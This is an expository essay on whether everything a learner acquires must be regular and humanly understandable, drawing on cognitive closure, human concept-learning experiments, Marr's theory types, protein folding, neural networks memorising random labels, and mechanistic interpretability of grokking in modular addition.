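The philosopher Colin McGinn defended the opposite view in a 1989 article, *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, people can grasp things that monkeys cannot, and McGinn sees no reason to assume that people can grasp everything. He thinks humans are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. We learn about experiences only through introspection and about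 the brain only through observation, and he argues that neither can supply a concept that connects the two.

McGinn insists that this property is natural and that a different sort of mind might grasp it easily. This answers Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism, because the obstacle would be in the human mind, not in the world.

Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals. A monkey is not baffled by electrons, because it cannot ask about them. People can ask the questions that McGinn thinks they cannot answer, and language lets them build new concepts out of old ones without any obvious limit. That is a real difference, but being able to ask a question does not guarantee being able to answer it. The fact that nobody has solved the problem of consciousness is also weak evidence for McGinn's view, since people failed to explain inheritance for thousands of years before they succeeded.

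Neither side has established its main claim. Deutsch does not prove that explanation has a threshold like the one in computing, and McGinn's case rests on a disputed argument about a single property. It would also be hard to give an example of something no human could understand, because describing it well enough to convince anyone would be a step towards understanding it.

### What people find simple

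Psychologists can measure how well people learn rules of different lengths. Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, tested how hard it is for people to learn concepts that combine a few yes-or-no features. He drew "amoebas" whose nuclei varied in features such as shape, size and shading. In each round, volunteers had 10 to 20 seconds to study all the possible amoebas, sorted on one screen into members and non-members of an invented species. They then saw the amoebas one at a time and said whether each belonged to the species.

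Feldman measured each concept's Boolean complexity, the length of the shortest formula for it that uses only "and", "or" and "not". Length is the number of features in the formula, counting repeats. "Large and round, or large and not round" has a length of 4, but it means the same as "large", so its complexity is 1. "Large and round, or small and not round" also has a length of 4, and its complexity is 4 because it has no shorter equivalent.

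In 1961, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied concepts with three features and four members, which come in six types. Listing the four members in full takes 12 mentions of a feature. The shortest formulas for the six types take 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matches the order of difficulty the researchers found. Feldman extended the test to 41 types with three or four features, using 215 volunteers. Accuracy fell as complexity rose. People also did better when the concept's members were the smaller group, even though swapping members and non-members leaves the complexity unchanged. Together the two factors explained about half of the variation in performance.

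The result is evidence that human learning responds to the same kind of regularity that lets a computer compress data. When *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* reviewed the evidence a few years later, most theorists still held that people learn concepts by storing examples, with little or no summarising. Feldman's finding counts against the purest versions of these theories.

This result is much weaker evidence for premise 3. If difficulty rises with the length of the shortest formula, a rule whose shortest formula mentions features a million times should be far too difficult for people, even if it is much shorter than a list of cases. The law also left half of the variation unexplained, and the unexplained share was larger for concepts with four features than for those with three, so the law was already less exact at the upper end of a very small range. In *The logic of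 human learning*, Chater (2000) called the result important but stressed how restricted its domain was, and asked whether it would extend to other kinds of concept.

But volunteers with 20 seconds and no notes are far from the limits of what people can understand in principle. Teaching could help even with the hardest of the six types. Features appear ten times in its shortest formula, but someone who has the concept of an even number can state the rule in one line: an amoeba belongs to the species exactly when an even number of its three features take a certain value. The rule is just as short for 20 features, but a theorem by the mathematician Valeriy Khrapchenko implies that features must then appear at least 400 times in a formula with only "and", "or" and "not". So whether a rule is short for a person depends on the concepts that person has, and people can learn new ones.

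The psychologist Graeme Halford studied tasks in which people have to consider several variables together. If fertiliser increases a crop only in wet soil, two variables interact, fertiliser and soil moisture. If this is true of only one variety of wheat, three variables interact, and nobody can fully describe the effect of one without mentioning the other two. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, asked people to interpret graphs of such interactions. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three variables to four, and with five, people did no better than chance. Halford and colleagues concluded that people can process at most about four interacting variables.

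People can consider only a limited amount at one time, but they can still understand a car engine with hundreds of parts, because they can study the fuel pump separately and then treat it as one thing. *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the capacity of working memory in young adults at three to five meaningful items, and each item can contain a great deal. Halford and colleagues deliberately chose problems that are hard to divide into parts and study separately.

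The limit therefore matters most for things whose parts all depend on each other. According to the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, people who face too many variables may simplify the task by leaving some out, and so make the wrong decision. They may not notice the omission, and then they will also think they understand.

### Knowledge without a theory

Valiant draws a distinction that directly conflicts with premise 3. He calls knowledge theoryful if a good predictive theory covers it, and theoryless if not. An astronomer who predicts a planet's orbit from Newton's laws has theoryful knowledge, as does a card player who calculates the probabilities of an opponent's hand. But no equation guarantees success in a job interview or in choosing someone to marry, and Valiant thinks the great majority of effective human behaviour is similarly theoryless. He recalls John von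 Neumann's 1947 remark that people who doubt that mathematics is simple have not realised how complicated life is.

Valiant holds that living things acquired all these abilities by learning from their surroundings, either during their own lives or through the evolution of their ancestors. He believes that computer science can explain how such learning works even where the result is theoryless. Like Lillicrap and Kording, he expects more success in understanding how a system learns than in understanding what it has learned.

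Valiant adds, however, that the distinction is relative to the knower. Physicists have a theory of gravity and mechanics, while fish and birds move about successfully without one, so the same regularity is theoryful for the physicist and theoryless for the bird. This considerably weakens the case against premise 3. If human social skill is theoryless today, that may be because it has no compact theory or because people have not yet found it. Valiant's examples show that learning does not need a theory and that success at a task is no evidence that the learner has one, but they do not show that no theory exists.

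The neuroscientist David Marr (1977) gave a reason why there might sometimes be no theory to find. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he divided the solution of an information-processing problem into a theory of what is to be computed and why, and an algorithm for computing it. The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into waves of different frequencies, has a well-understood mathematical theory. Several quite different algorithms can compute it, but the theory is the same for all of them. Marr said that such a problem has a Type 1 theory.

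Other problems may have only a Type 2 theory. Marr had in mind cases where many processes act at the same time and their interaction "is its own simplest description". Physicists can usually treat electrical forces separately from gravity, which makes simple theories possible. When several influences of similar importance act together, they can't be studied one by one. An accurate account has to include all of them, and running the whole set of processes may be the only way to see what they do. Marr added that there is a spectrum between the two types.

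A Type 2 process can still be perfectly regular, because a set of interacting processes may have a far shorter description than a list of everything they produce. Premises 1 and 2 could therefore hold for it while premise 3 failed. It would also be a natural example of the kind of problem Halford's volunteers could not solve, with many more than five variables.

Marr warned that a tidy theory can also mislead. Béla Julesz had proposed that people can tell two visual textures apart only if the textures differ in simple statistics, such as how often two points a certain distance apart have the same brightness. The theory was elegant and fitted much of the evidence, but Julesz found textures that differ in these statistics and still look the same to people. Marr thought that people tell textures apart through a messy collection of grouping processes in the visual system, and that the statistical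 theory only approximated the results of these processes. He suspected that the grammar of natural languages might be similar. Someone who learned Julesz's theory could have made many correct predictions but would have been wrong about why they came true.

### Protein folding

Marr's leading candidate for a problem with a Type 2 theory was predicting how a protein, which is a chain of amino acids, folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. At any moment during folding, only a few of the possible interactions between the chain's parts matter, but those few are decisive. If most of the interactions are crucial at some stage, any theory that leaves some out will be wrong. Marr observed that the most promising work of his time used brute force, simulating the chain and its surroundings in detail until the shape became stable.

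Protein folding also shows how regularity and depth can occur together. There are 20 standard amino acids, so a chain of 100 has about 10<sup>130</sup> possible sequences. The same physical laws govern all of them and fit into a textbook. Yet deriving even one protein's shape from those laws by simulation can take an enormous amount of computation.

In 2020, DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a neural network that predicted the final shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments can determine them. It predicts a protein's shape from its sequence and the sequences of related proteins in other organisms, without simulating folding in the way that Marr described. Two positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein. The network learned from this kind of evidence and from the large collection of shapes that biologists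 had already worked out.

AlphaFold showed that one can predict a protein's folded structure without following how it folds. Predicting the structure is a different target from the one in Marr's example, so AlphaFold's success does not refute his suggestion about folding. It does show how easily people can mistake the difficulty of one method for the difficulty of a problem.

Researchers disagree about how much physics such predictors have learned. In a 2022 paper, Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane compared the sequences of partial structures generated by several predictors, including AlphaFold 2, with laboratory evidence about how proteins fold. The predicted sequences carried some information about the folding route, but less than a trivial rule based on features such as chain length. In the same year, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov reported that AlphaFold could rank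 candidate shapes for a protein very accurately without any evolutionary evidence. They concluded that it had learned an approximation to the physical energy of a folded protein, and that it used evolutionary evidence to find a good starting point for its search. The two results are compatible, since a network could rank finished shapes accurately while containing little information about how proteins reach them.

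Later tests found narrower kinds of knowledge. In 2024, Zhidian Zhang, Ovchinnikov and colleagues found that ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences, predicts which parts of a protein touch largely by recalling statistics about pairs of short sequence patterns that occur together. In 2025, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested AlphaFold 3 and similar systems, which predict how small molecules attach to proteins. They altered the site on the protein so that the molecule should no longer have bound there, but the systems often put it in the same place anyway. This result fits heavy reliance on similar cases in the training data better than it fits a general grasp of the forces involved.

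These findings agree with the hypothesis in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that the competence of deep networks typically consists of many locally reliable fragments instead of a few reusable principles. If that is true of protein predictors, an accurate account of how they work might be long and untidy, but protein folding itself could still have a simple theory.

Part of folding turned out to be simpler than Marr's example suggests. In 1998, Kevin Plaxco, Kim Simons and David Baker found that much of the enormous variation in folding speed among small proteins correlates with a single number, the average distance along the chain between parts that touch in the folded protein. Proteins whose touching parts are close together on the chain tend to fold faster. This number is easy to understand, though it does not give a protein's shape and works less well for larger proteins.

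Marr had allowed for such discoveries. He wrote that finding a Type 1 theory settles the matter, but failing to find one does not show that none exists. A large program that solves a problem may even make the search harder, because the few decisions that matter can be hard to pick out from the many small ones that any working program requires. His warning applies more strongly to a trained network, which has millions of weights and no programmer who can explain their values.

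## Networks that memorise random labels

Networks can, in one sense, easily learn labels chosen at random, which should be impossible if learning requires regularity. They acquire something with no pattern for anyone to understand, which makes this the simplest challenge to the argument.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories such as "frog" and "truck". It has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs. They then replaced each training label with one chosen at random from the ten and trained the same kind of network again. One frog might now be labelled "truck" and another "ship", and each photograph kept its new label throughout training. They also tried this with ImageNet, which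 has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Photographs | Training labels | Correct on training set | Correct on test set | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% | 10% |
| ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% | 0.1% |

Networks trained on random labels reproduced all or nearly all of those labels but did no better than guessing on new examples. Training took only a little longer than with true labels. The networks could also fit images of random pixels.

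These results were awkward for learning theory. The PAC bound guarantees generalisation when a learner chooses from few enough rules, but a network that can fit any labelling of 50,000 photographs in ten categories has at least 10<sup>50,000</sup> rules to choose from. The bound then requires about 800,000 examples, sixteen times as many as there were, to guarantee the 14 per cent error that the CIFAR-10 network achieved with true labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the puzzle as how a learning algorithm can generalise well even though its class of models is not simple.

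However, the experiment supports premise 1, which predicts that a network will not generalise once the regularity is removed from its data. The two CIFAR-10 networks had the same architecture and training procedure, and only the labels differed. When Zhang and colleagues randomised some of the labels, the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, up to the 90 per cent expected from guessing.

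### How fitting noise differs from fitting real data

A network that can memorise 50,000 random labels might do the same with real ones and only appear to have found patterns. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) looked for differences between training on real data and training on random data. They trained a network from 100 random starting points, each time with a single pass through the data, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, which makes sense if the network picks up patterns that some examples fit better than others. When the images were random noise, error rates varied between examples no more than chance would predict.

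They also trained networks on data in which between 20 and 80 per cent of the labels were random. Accuracy on new images with true labels peaked before the networks had fitted the whole training set, then fell as they fitted the random labels. The networks had learned the general patterns before memorising the random labels.

Arpit and colleagues found that enlarging the training set lengthened training much more for noise than for real data. A new photograph of a frog mostly repeats what the network has learned from earlier ones, but the network has to store every random example separately. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, hindered the memorisation of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data.

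A network trained on random labels still learns some regularities, because the photographs themselves have structure. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that such a network picks up properties of the images, and that these can help when it later trains on real labels, though under some conditions they hurt. The random labels contain nothing that could apply to a new image.

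### Whether memorising is learning

These networks did not generalise from their random labels, so they do not contradict premise 1. But the argument's conclusion covers anything a learner can acquire, and the CIFAR-10 network acquired 50,000 labels. Each label, chosen at random from ten, takes about 3.3 bits to record, so the whole set takes about 166,000 bits, and almost no such set has a noticeably shorter description. If acquiring these labels counts as learning, then learning does not require regularity, and the first step of the argument fails.

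Restricting the conclusion to what a learner can generalise about works only if memorising can be separated from generalising, and there is good evidence that it often cannot be. Excluding memorised labels seems reasonable in itself, since a hard disk can also store 50,000 random labels without being beyond human understanding.

### Why generalising can require memorising

Vitaly Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a learner may have to memorise individual examples to do well on new ones. (He is not the Feldman who tested people on amoebas.) He observes that a category such as "bird" contains many distinct kinds of image, such as different species seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few kinds are common and a great many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. A learner may be unable to classify a rare kind correctly until it has seen an example.

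Suppose a learner has 1,000 labelled photographs. Ten common kinds account for 80 per cent of all photographs in the world, 100 uncommon kinds for 10 per cent, and 10,000 very rare kinds for the last 10 per cent. Photographs of the same kind always have the same label, but the label of one kind gives no information about the label of another. The learner can expect the following:

| | Uncommon kinds | Very rare kinds |
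|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 10,000 |
| Share of all photographs, per kind | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Kinds that appear exactly once in the training set | about 37 | about 99 |
| Accuracy gained by memorising those labels | 3.7 points | 0.1 points |

The last row assumes that the learner would otherwise get these kinds wrong. The training set contains about 136 photographs that are the only ones of their kind. Memorising 37 of them is well worth it, but memorising the other 99 is almost useless. Because the learner has only one example of each kind, it cannot distinguish the 37 from the rest, so it has to memorise all 136 to gain the 3.7 points. For the same reason, it may have to memorise some incorrect labels.

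Feldman proved a general version of this. A learner's expected error is at least

(the lowest achievable error) + *τm*,

where *m* is the expected number of one-off examples whose labels the learner fails to reproduce, and *τ* is the average frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. In the example above, *τ* is about 0.028 per cent. Feldman's own example has 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, with the second most common kind half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 per cent of the examples are then one-offs. If there are ten equally common labels, a learner that does not fit the one-offs adds about 7 percentage points to an error that could have been about 15 per cent.

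Testing this on real networks requires knowing which labels they have memorised. Feldman defines an example's memorisation score as the probability that the learner predicts its given label after training on the full dataset, minus that probability after training without the example. A typical image of a frog scores close to 0, because the other frog images are enough to classify it. An image of a frog labelled "truck" scores close to 1 if the network fits that label.

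Measuring the memorisation of each photograph directly would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70 per cent of the data, and compared the networks that had seen a given photograph with those that had not. For about 32 per cent of ImageNet's training photographs, the networks that had seen the photograph were more likely to label it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing all of these photographs reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for removing the same number at random, even though they included outliers and mislabelled images.

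Feldman and Zhang then looked for single training photographs that strongly affected whether a network classified a particular test photograph correctly. In CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, they found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 test photographs. Most of these test photographs depended on just one training photograph. Training without the influential photographs reduced accuracy on the 888 from about 72 to 45 per cent. Overall accuracy fell from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent, and the lower accuracy on those 888 accounted for nearly all of that drop. Feldman's theory predicts this result if each memorised photograph mainly helps the network classify others of its own rare kind.

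Some of the effect comes from flaws in the data. CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates and photographs from the same series, and these made up almost all of the strongest pairs. But more than 80 per cent of the pairs were weaker, and most of these showed similar things without coming from the same series. The amount of memorisation also depends on the task. Feldman and Zhang found only 35 pairs in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that has little variety and many examples of each digit. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites further support from language tasks, but cautions that some of the theoretical settings in which memorisation is provably necessary may not resemble typical datasets.

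Restricting the argument to generalisation therefore does not get rid of memorised labels. In the example with 1,000 photographs, the full target is regular, since 10,110 labels, one for each kind, cover an unlimited number of photographs, and premises 1 and 2 both hold. But if the labels of different kinds are unrelated, they cannot be described by anything shorter than a list, so under premise 3 people would have to understand a description that is largely a list.

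People might not even recognise what the entries in such a list are about. Feldman notes that the kinds need not match human categories, because they depend on how the learner represents its input. His experiments with Zhang are fairly reassuring, since a person could easily see the resemblance in most of the pairs they inspected.

### Facts that no rule predicts

Language models have to store many arbitrary facts. Ada Lovelace's birthday was 10 December, and knowing every other mathematician's birthday would not help anyone guess hers. A model can give the date only if it has memorised it or can look it up.

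In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store in this way. They trained small language models on strings of 64 symbols, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each string takes 704 bits to write down, and knowing one string doesn't help to predict another. After training, they calculated how many fewer bits it would take to write down all the strings with the model than without it, and counted that saving as the amount memorised. As they increased the number of strings, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (the model's adjustable numbers, mainly its weights). A model with 6.86 million parameters could store about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings.

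The figure varies between studies. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 for small models in a similar test with random labels. All these measurements show how much the models stored with the training methods used, and a better method might store more. In both the 2026 experiments and those of Morris and colleagues, however, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

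Storing a day of the year takes about 8.5 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the birthdays of a million people would take about 2.4 million parameters, not counting whatever the model needs to recognise the names. That is a tiny part of a model with 8 billion parameters.

A language model may be trained on far more text than it can store. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly a two-thousandth of that text. Lossless compression can't shrink text nearly that much. When Morris and colleagues trained their models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. When trained on more text than they could hold, the models memorised less of each passage and began to do better on new text. One explanation they suggest is that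 a model with no room left for separate passages has to store what the passages have in common. If so, limited memory pushes models towards learning regularities, although they can still store many arbitrary facts.

### An attempt to explain how a model recalls facts

In 2023, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried to work out how a language model retrieves a memorised fact. They chose Pythia 2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters that can name the sport played by each of 1,500 athletes. They isolated five layers, with about 50,000 units, that reliably produced the sport from the athlete's name, but they could not explain how these layers do it.

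They then asked whether the kind of explanation they wanted could exist. Interpretability researchers usually try to break a network's computation down into steps whose intermediate results mean something. For example, one unit in an image classifier might respond to a vertical edge on the left of the picture. "Vertical edge on the left" is a much shorter and more useful description of this unit than a list of its outputs for every image. This description is possible because many images have such an edge and the edge helps to classify them.

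Arbitrary facts have no such shared properties. Knowing that LeBron James played for the Lakers doesn't help anyone work out Donovan Mitchell's team. Many athletes are called George, but the name does little to predict their sport. If some shared property of the names predicted the answer, a learner could use it for new names, and the task would no longer be pure memorisation. A unit that outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge may therefore have no better description than the list of its outputs. The DeepMind team concluded that a network that only memorises can be interpreted in the usual way only by writing out its whole lookup table.

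This conclusion follows almost directly from the definition of pure memorisation, but few real tasks fit that definition exactly. The team compare some of them to forming English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but the plural of "child" has to be memorised. Even their own task was not quite pure memorisation, since the last part of a name alone predicts the sport better than an uninformed guess. In such cases, researchers can hope to explain the part of the computation that follows a rule of thumb, but the exceptions would remain a lookup table.

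### What there is to understand in a lookup table

The DeepMind team's conclusion is about what the intermediate results mean. It leaves open whether people can understand how a network stores its table, and in at least one case they can. Zhang and colleagues proved that a simple network can fit any labels by showing how to build one. They combine the pixels of each image into a single number, different for every image, and put the images in order of their numbers. The network has one unit per image, which is zero for earlier images and active from its own image onward. The first image therefore activates only the first unit, whose weight can be set to give the right label. The second image activates the first two units. The first weight is already fixed, so the second is set to make up the difference, and so on for the remaining images. For the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10, this takes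 about 103,000 weights.

Anyone who follows this construction understands the mechanism at the highest grade, because they can explain how the network stores each label and why it always returns the right one. But their only explanation for why a particular frog image has the label "truck" is that a random number generator picked it.

Networks that learn their tables through training are much less neatly organised. Feldman and Zhang tested whether memorisation happens mainly in the last layer, where it would be relatively easy to find. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, kept everything except the last layer, and retrained only that layer on random subsets of the data. This left 38 examples with a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. Most of the memorised information must therefore already have been in the earlier layers.

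Researchers have partly explained how language models retrieve facts. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how models complete sentences such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They found several independent mechanisms that each contribute towards the answer, and the correct country gets the highest total when these contributions are added up.

A table of arbitrary facts is therefore a poor candidate for an alien concept. A person can read and check any entry, and the machine has no insight into the entries beyond what people have. An entry may well have a reason, such as the contract that took an athlete to a team, but nobody can work it out from the athlete's name. Random labels have no such reason. But a long table can follow from a short rule, as tables of chess endgames do, and then there is more to understand than the entries themselves.

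Memorisation is a problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's suggestion that explanations should grow more slowly than the number of parameters. The amount of random data a full network stores grows in proportion to its parameters, so a complete account of its contents must grow just as fast. An optimist can reply that an explanation needs to cover only the storage scheme, which may be short, and can leave the contents to a list. That is enough for someone who wants to know how the network works, but not for someone who wants to predict the network's output for a particular input, such as a question about Ada Lovelace.

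## The network that learned modular addition

One small network first memorised its examples, like the networks trained on random labels, and then switched to a rule that researchers worked out in detail. This network is the strongest case for the argument because people came to understand a mechanism that had been opaque.

Modular addition works like addition on a clock face. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Modulo 113, the count returns to 0 when it reaches 113, so 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113 = 17. The function the network had to learn is extremely regular, because a one-line rule covers all 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 112.

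### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on datasets generated by simple rules like this one. Some networks got every training example right while doing no better than chance on new ones. Much later in training, they began to get the new ones right too, sometimes perfectly. Power and colleagues called this delayed success "grokking". It took more training when the training set was smaller.

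In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) investigated what happens inside such a network. They used a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It had about 227,000 weights, with one attention layer, which moves information between positions in the input, and one ordinary layer of units. It received two numbers and an equals sign, and scored each of the 113 possible answers. The numbers were input as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicated that 50 is closer to 51 than to 3.

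The network was trained on 30 per cent of the pairs of numbers, about 3,830, and tested on the rest. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent.

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in tasks where it normally occurs. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in methods as simple as linear regression.

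### Numbers as angles

The trained network turns each number into an angle, which corresponds to one of 113 points evenly spaced around a circle. It places the number *n* at the angle *wn*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. With *k* = 14, each increase of 1 in *n* moves 14 points round the circle. The number 50 then lands on point 22, at 70.1°, and 80 lands on point 103, at 328.1°. The two angles add up to 398.2°, which is the same direction as 38.2°, the angle for 17. Dropping the full turn has the same effect as subtracting 113 from 130. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds by combining lengths along a line.

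The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the point on the circle. It combines two angles using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

For 50 and 80, the cosine is 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) = 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2°. The output layer then scores every candidate answer *c* with a third identity:

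cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*).

For *c* = 17, *a* + *b* − *c* is 113, which makes exactly *k* full turns, so the cosine is 1, its highest value, at every frequency. Because 113 is prime, every other answer leaves an incomplete turn and scores less than 1.

With a single frequency, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the correct one. At *k* = 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, but at *k* = 35 it scores −0.990. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. If all five counted equally, the correct answer, 17, would score 5 and no other answer would score more than about 2.6.

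### Testing the account

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activity throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers changed. They used a Fourier transform to identify the waves in the weights that represent the input numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present, and the later parts of the network used five of them. A weighted sum of the five cosines from the third identity accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. In 433 of the 512 units in the ordinary layer, a formula using one frequency accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variation in activity.

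A pattern like this could be a by-product of some other computation. Nanda and colleagues therefore also used ablation, which means removing or replacing a part and seeing what happens. They measured the effect on the network's loss, the error that training reduces:

| Change to the network | Effect on loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 units with their formulas | 3% higher, accuracy unchanged |
| Remove any one of the five frequencies from the scores | much higher |
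| Remove everything else from the scores | 70% lower |
| Keep only the unit activity that carries the five sines and cosines to the output | 50% lower |
| Remove only that activity | worse than giving all answers equal scores |

These results are good evidence that the waves are the mechanism. The network failed when the waves were removed and did slightly better when everything else was removed, so the part they don't explain was mostly noise.

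Others have since found the same structure in new networks. *Grokking modular arithmetic*, by Andrey Gromov (2023), gives a formula for the weights of a network that does modular addition. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a network had to combine modular addition with looking up the values of variables, and one of its units matched Gromov's formula almost perfectly. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) used an artificial multilingual version of the task, and five waves were again necessary and sufficient to preserve the networks' performance.

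### How the rule replaced the memorised answers

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they measured how much the network was already using them at earlier stages of training. One measure was the loss with only those frequencies left in the scores. Another was the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, which shows how well the network does by memory alone.

For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its examples and did not use the frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, removing the frequencies increasingly hurt its performance on the training pairs. The rule was gradually replacing the memorised answers, although the network's loss on new pairs had hardly changed. The sudden improvement on new pairs came after the rule had formed, between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost what remained of the memorised answers.

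The likely cause is weight decay, a common training technique that continually shrinks all the weights. This favours solutions that need smaller weights, and the rule needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks did not grok. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained grokking in 2023 as a competition between memorising and generalising, then used this account to predict two effects and confirmed both. In one, called ungrokking, a network that has already generalised goes back to memorising when it trains further on a much smaller dataset.

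This gives some support to the extra premise that learners capture regular targets by manageable computations. If training penalises large weights, a compact rule has an advantage over a long list of answers. But a network with small weights may not have a description that a person can follow, and the experiments with rule 54 suggested that learners with limited computing power can learn something longer than the rule.

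Even with this explanation, Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when the jump would come. They could calculate these measures only after finding out which frequencies the finished network used.

### Clocks and pizzas

Later in 2023, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that not every network adds this way. Zhong and colleagues trained many networks on addition modulo 59. Some used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, while others also placed the numbers on circles but combined them differently. Zhong and colleagues called the first method the Clock and the second the Pizza.

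In the Pizza method, the network takes the point halfway between the two numbers on a circle instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, for example, 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4. The halfway point lies towards 2 o'clock for the first two pairs and in the opposite direction, towards 8, for the third. All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the point is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it is in.

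The method fails when the numbers are opposite each other. The centre of the clock is halfway between 1 and 7 and also halfway between 2 and 8, although the sums are different. Networks make up for this by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. One Pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it with a single circle, and 91.4 per cent with three.

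Zhong and colleagues have strong evidence for the Pizza. With one circle left, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in that network's scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. They could also explain why a network used one method or the other. The Clock has to multiply numbers that depend on the two inputs, which attention makes possible, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary units can easily produce. As the researchers weakened the attention, networks switched from the Clock to the Pizza.

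Many networks used neither method, which is a more worrying result for an optimist. Of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly, only about 34 per cent passed a strict test for representing the numbers as circles. Between 6 and 12 per cent of networks with two to four layers did. In some of the rest, the numbers formed a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left these methods for later work.

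*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents the Clock and the Pizza as versions of a single, more abstract method based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine any whole number below 15. Because 59 is prime, it has no smaller divisors to use in this way, but units can use approximate divisors. A unit with frequency 15 that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it, since 59/15 is about 3.9. Groups of units with different spacings together single out one answer. If this is correct, the case fits Marr's picture of one theory with several algorithms, and someone who had studied only the Clock could understand the theory but still be wrong about how a particular network worked.

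### Three accounts of one task

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two members that meets certain conditions. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form another group, in which combining two reorderings means doing one after the other, which gives a reordering again. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine two such reorderings.

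They concluded that the networks do it with matrices, which are grids of numbers that transform points in space. Every reordering can be given a matrix so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined reordering. On their account, the network turns both inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with each possible answer. The matrices for modular addition are rotations, so the Clock is a special case. In the network they studied most closely, two families of matrices accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the scores, and they recovered the matrices from the activity of its units. All the networks they examined used the same method, but the choice of matrices varied between training runs.

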